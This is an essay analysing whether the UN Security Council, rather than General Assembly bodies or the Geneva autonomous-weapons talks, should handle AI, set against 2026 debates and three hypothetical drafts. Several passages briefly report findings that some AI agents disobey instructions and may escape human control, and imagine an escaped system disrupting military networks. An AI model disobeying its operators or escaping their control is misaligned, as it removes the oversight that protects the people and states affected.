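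Mentions of new technology have caused disagreement even in texts on subjects the Council already accepts. On 11 September 2026, the Council marked 25 years since the attacks on the United States, and members were set to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Talks had reportedly been tense over the wording on new technology and over which groups to name, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which carried the UN's news report.

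Latvia, which held the presidency in November 2026, tried to reassure objectors in advance. According to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*, Latvian ambassador Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes told journalists that AI would stay on the Council's agenda, but that the Council did not intend to set global rules for it, a task that remained with the General Assembly. Margaret Beckett had made a similar promise about the climate negotiations in 2007.

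Latvia also kept its debate close to the Council's ordinary work. The debate covered early warning, mediation, peacekeeping and post-conflict recovery, as announced in WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). Vietnam's delegate could therefore support more use of AI in peacekeeping while insisting that technology must not replace diplomacy, according to VietnamPlus' *Le Vietnam appelle à mettre les technologies au service de la paix* (2026).

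The Latvian president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired the debate and went somewhat beyond this frame. He called for developers to test AI models before release, for independent evaluations and for sharing information about incidents, according to Mixnews, a Latvian news site. These are general rules for an industry, and by his own ambassador's account the Assembly would have to write them. He also said that respect for sovereignty still mattered. India, which has a quite different view of the Council, appealed to the same principle that day.

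On 23 October 2026 Latvia and Greece launched an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which they chair together, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. They planned its first meeting for November. Though modest, the group may be the most lasting product of the Council's AI meetings. It resembles the expert group on climate and security that Germany and its partners set up in 2020. Such a group lets interested members study a subject regularly but cannot speak for the Council.

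## How the objections would bear on a Council decision about AI

The Council has discussed AI repeatedly without adopting a text on it, so objectors have so far been able to oppose only the meetings themselves. Faced with a draft resolution or statement, a government that says AI belongs elsewhere would have to name the other forum and show that the forum could do what the draft proposes.

### What the other forums can do

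The General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for forty experts to serve three-year terms on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in a personal capacity. Each year they must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report summarising research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary. Neither body can adopt rules, and the Assembly limited both to non-military AI.

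An earlier draft of the terms of reference would have had governments negotiate a declaration, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The adopted text only asks the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold consultations on "common understandings". The Assembly may then decide, in the session that opens in September 2027, whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue, so a government that tells the Council to wait for them is pointing to bodies whose future is undecided.

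The Assembly created them by consensus, but the United States has since turned against the Panel. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and objected that the Panel overreached its mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Other states make much the same complaint about the Security Council. India supports the Panel but wants it to stay within narrow limits. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*, its ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), warned against letting the Panel become "a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription".

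The Assembly deals with military AI separately. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, it affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI and asked the Secretary-General for a report, mainly on uses other than autonomous weapons. At its next session it decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on that report. The vote was 167 to five, with five abstentions, according to the UN meeting summary. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Russia and the United States also opposed an Assembly text demanding human control over nuclear command systems.

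The Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has made the most progress. Its mandate is to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument should be binding (UN, 2025). Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, confirmed at a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted.

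On 21 November the review conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in an Assembly committee to negotiate one. But the weapons convention has 128 parties, which leaves out about a third of UN members. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and because the convention works by consensus, any one of them could have blocked the text.

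Russia has also taken AI to the Assembly. On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee (Economic and Financial) approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, Kommersant reported. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Those in favour included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to TASS. The draft supports the Panel and the Dialogue and excludes military uses. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

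Only 79 of the UN's 193 members voted for a text supporting bodies that the Assembly had created by consensus fifteen months earlier. Russia's deputy ambassador said the disagreement was mostly over sharing technology and development assistance. Keeping AI out of the Council would therefore not end the argument over who gains from AI, but it would let every state vote on the matter without any state being able to veto the result.

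| Forum | Most it can produce | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | A yearly report that prescribes nothing | Military AI |
| Global Dialogue | A co-chairs' summary; "common understandings" from 2027 | Military AI |
| Assembly exchanges on military AI | Shared views for later Assembly texts | Civilian AI |
| Geneva expert group | A draft instrument on autonomous weapons, by consensus | All other AI |
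| Global Mechanism on cybersecurity | Norms and practical measures, by consensus | AI dangers that do not involve computer attacks |

The three hypothetical drafts below range from a request that would place almost no burden on states to an order that would apply inside their laboratories.

| Hypothetical draft | Main objection | Forum objectors would name | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings on AI | Duplication | Scientific Panel | Nine members, if they arrange each briefing separately |
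| Statement that loss of control could threaten peace | A first step towards coercion | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | All fifteen members |
| Chapter VII duties on states that host AI developers | Lawmaking by fifteen states | A treaty negotiated through the Assembly | Above all the United States and China |

### A request for regular briefings

If a draft asked the Secretary-General to brief the Council every six months on developments in AI that affect international peace and security, the competence claim would be weak because a briefing is only a discussion. The sovereignty claim would also be weak because the request would oblige only the Secretary-General, not any government, to act. Russia would find it particularly hard to object on principle. Security Council Report notes that in the October 2024 presidential statement on science, all fifteen members committed to considering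 scientific advances more systematically, especially their effect on peace and security.

Objectors could still call the briefings redundant, because the Panel's co-chairs already update the Assembly up to twice a year and every Council member can attend. The Panel's mandate also excludes military AI, the part of the subject that concerns the Council most. If Council members pressed the co-chairs about targeting software or nuclear command, India could fairly say they were asking a scientific body to exceed its agreed mandate. The sponsors would do better to ask about military AI through the Secretary-General, whom the Assembly has already asked to report on it.

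A formal request in a presidential statement would need the agreement of all fifteen members, and Russia or the United States could veto a resolution containing one. The sponsors might argue that a request for briefings is procedural and so cannot be vetoed. That would invite a second dispute, because the great powers declared in 1945 that a permanent member may also veto the decision on whether a question is procedural.

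Sponsors could more easily hold the briefings without a standing request, since each one would need only nine votes. According to El Balad, Latvia and Greece set up their informal expert group on technology with eight other Council members, so ten governments have already shown an interest. But this method depends on who sits on the Council. Greece leaves at the end of 2026, and a later president may prefer another subject.

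### A statement that loss of control could threaten peace

A second draft might have the Council recognise that a loss of human control over an AI system "could threaten international peace and security". This wording is close to the Council's cautious phrase about AIDS in 2000 and well short of its finding on Ebola in 2014. The draft would make no determination under Article 39 and impose no duty. Objectors would worry that it could be cited later to support binding rules, since supporters of the 2004 weapons rules had quoted the presidential statement of 1992.

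The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 paper on the Council and AI, argues that when states repeat a concept in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and reports by the Secretary-General, they contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty. It adds that the repetition makes some positions harder to defend politically. The paper presents these effects as desirable, but they give objecting governments some reason to worry because they are what those governments are trying to prevent. The governments have more to fear from the political pressure than from new law. Custom requires general practice among states, and a statement by the Council's fifteen members is poor evidence of that when other states openly dispute it.

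The sponsors would also need to show that such an event could endanger peace, and the Panel's first report supports half of that argument. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, growing evidence that some already do not, and no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. These findings make a loss of control plausible, but they do not show that it would lead to violence. To show that, the sponsors would need a more specific case, such as an escaped system disrupting a rival's military networks and the rival mistaking the disruption for an attack. A statement limited to such cases would fit the cautious reading of the Charter and be much easier to defend than one about AI in general.

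A government that considers the statement premature could ask the Council to wait for the next report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, due before the Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. But the Panel's *Preliminary Report* warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to respond. The Panel can help estimate how likely a loss of control is, but it cannot tell governments what that implies for peace and security without straying into military questions and policy advice. The Geneva group is no substitute, because it deals with weapons, and a civilian model that escapes from a company's servers is not a weapon.

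Sponsors who wanted the widest support could go to the Assembly first, as the Pacific islands did on climate change in 2009. States with no seat on the Council could vote for an Assembly resolution naming the danger, and the Council could then quote it. The Assembly would have to go beyond the civilian limits it set in resolution 79/325, but a majority could do that in a new resolution at any time.

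The sponsors would need the consent of both Russia and the United States. Russia says such matters belong in specialised forums, and the United States would probably see a Council decision as the first step towards global governance. The usual remedy, a clause affirming the proper forum, could make matters worse. Developing countries would want the clause to name the Panel and the Dialogue, but the United States objects to the Panel. France and Tunisia faced the same problem in 2020, when they could not name the World Health Organization without losing the American vote. The sponsors could refer to "relevant United Nations processes" instead, but such a vague phrase would reassure fewer of the states the clause is meant to reassure.

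### Chapter VII duties on states that host AI developers

The third hypothetical draft would follow the model of resolution 1540. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council would require every state where companies develop the most capable AI systems to license those companies, have their systems tested before release, report serious incidents to a Council committee and keep the legal power to halt a dangerous system.

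The objections would be strongest against a Council decision that imposed duties concerning AI. The duties would be general and permanent, like those that Egypt and India criticised in 2004, and they would prevail over any AI treaty negotiated later. The Council would first have to find a threat to the peace, and the AI incidents of 2026 do not amount to one. Sponsors could answer, as Algeria and Switzerland did in 2004, that an urgent danger and a gap in the law justify an exception. They would have to show that the danger could not wait for a treaty.

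The representation claim would be weaker for AI than it was for resolution 1540 in 2004, when most of the burden fell on states that had no part in writing the rules. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports the Panel's finding that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Companies from these two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The duties would therefore fall mainly on two states that hold vetoes, while most other countries would gain some protection and give up very little. Nepal, for example, would have less reason to object than it did to resolution 1540.

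That would change if the United States and China agreed on rules designed for everyone else. A resolution could, for example, require a Council committee to approve large new AI laboratories and exempt existing ones. Governments that already resent export controls, including India's, would see the two leading powers as shutting others out of the field. Pakistan attacked the same kind of inequality over nuclear weapons in 2004. The other members would have good reason to scrutinize a resolution that both powers liked.

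The United States rejects international control of AI, so it would almost certainly veto the draft if the Council voted now. China says it accepts oversight within the UN framework, but saying so commits it to little while an American veto is almost certain. Seven elected members could defeat a draft by withholding their votes, but this would matter only if both countries supported it. The Council would probably adopt binding rules on AI only after a shock comparable to the September 11 attacks, which united the permanent members in 2001.

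Objectors would propose a treaty instead, and for a danger that develops over years a treaty has the better claim to legitimacy. Its serious weakness is that a state hosting a reckless developer can decline to join. The Council could bind that state unless it had a veto or a permanent member protected it. If the Council did legislate on AI, an end date would matter even more than it did for resolutions 1373 and 1540, because rules written for one year's AI systems could soon be useless or harmful, and a single permanent member could block their repeal.

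### Tasks that no other forum can perform

The claim that other forums suffice is partly true. Their mandates have gaps, but the Assembly chose some of them. It separated civilian from military AI, so none of its AI bodies can examine an incident that begins in a company's laboratory and ends in a military network. The Assembly could close this gap by a vote, so it is a poor reason to give the subject to the Council.

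Speed looks like a better argument for Council action. The Panel reports once a year, the Dialogue meets for two days and the Geneva group met for ten days in each of the past three years, so none of them could manage a crisis. But the full Assembly can meet in emergency session at short notice and recommend a response, so the Council's advantage is smaller than a comparison with the specialised forums suggests.

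Only the Council can require a state, without its consent, to stop an activity or accept an investigation. These powers matter most if a state shelters a dangerous AI project and ignores appeals. They matter much less for the ordinary supervision of AI companies, which national governments can already do if they choose.

The Council is also the only body that can put its own work in order, and much of the NYU paper is about this. It lists five gaps:

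- The Council has no regular source of technical expertise on AI risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled harm.
- It has not worked out when AI might amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- It makes too little use of AI in prevention, mediation, peacekeeping and sanctions monitoring.

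Encroachment is hardly an issue for three of these gaps. The Council would take nothing from the Assembly by getting better advice, asking how armed groups use AI in a war already on its agenda, or giving peacekeepers better tools. But closing the gaps on responsibility and Article 39 could lead to accusations against particular states and eventually to sanctions. Even so, working out in advance what would count as a threat to the peace might reassure cautious governments. With a clear test, they would also know which AI activities the Council considered outside its remit.

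The NYU Center on International Cooperation recommends adapting existing tools, including regular briefings and stronger use of expert panels. It considers a new agenda item or a dedicated Council body unrealistic because the permanent members disagree. A dedicated body would indeed struggle without their cooperation, but the Center is too pessimistic about the agenda item, since the Council added North Korea to its agenda in 2014 over Chinese and Russian opposition. Security Council Report (2026) also found in March that the Council is "not yet wired for purpose", but it recommended a working group that would include participants from outside government. Such a group could work informally, without a mandate from the whole Council.

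### The case against a Council that includes the AI powers

A critic can accept all of this and still consider the Council the wrong place for AI. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes the irony that a body whose permanent membership reflects the world of 1945 is debating technologies that change faster than diplomats can agree. The more serious problem is that the two countries that lead in AI can veto any measure against themselves, and Britain, France and Russia could shield their own military programmes in the same way. The NYU paper predicts that permanent members developing military AI will resist its regulation.

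The Assembly's vote on military AI supports the critics. Russia and the United States were two of only five states that voted against the informal exchanges, and the Assembly approved them anyway. In the Council, either country could have blocked the same text alone. Russia's preference for the Geneva group follows a similar logic, because it can prevent new restrictions on autonomous weapons there without casting a veto. It told the preparatory meeting in Geneva that discussing these weapons in other forums would be counterproductive and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on them.

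Rules on AI would still need the leading powers' consent if they were negotiated outside the Council. Those powers can block agreement in Geneva, decline to ratify a treaty, or ignore an Assembly recommendation, which the Assembly cannot enforce. But a large majority in the Assembly can put its view on record over their opposition, which shows how isolated they are and gives later negotiators a text to work from. This makes the Assembly the better place to start on general rules for AI developers.

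The argument has less force against briefings, or against a Council discussion of a particular incident, because neither requires the AI powers to accept a rule. They might even welcome a discussion of an incident. If an American system accidentally damaged a Chinese network, both governments would want to explain themselves before anyone retaliated, and other states would want to hear the explanation. A notification arrangement between the two governments might serve them better, but it would not help a third country whose hospitals or power grid the same system had also damaged. That country could bring the matter to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter, which lets any UN member do so.
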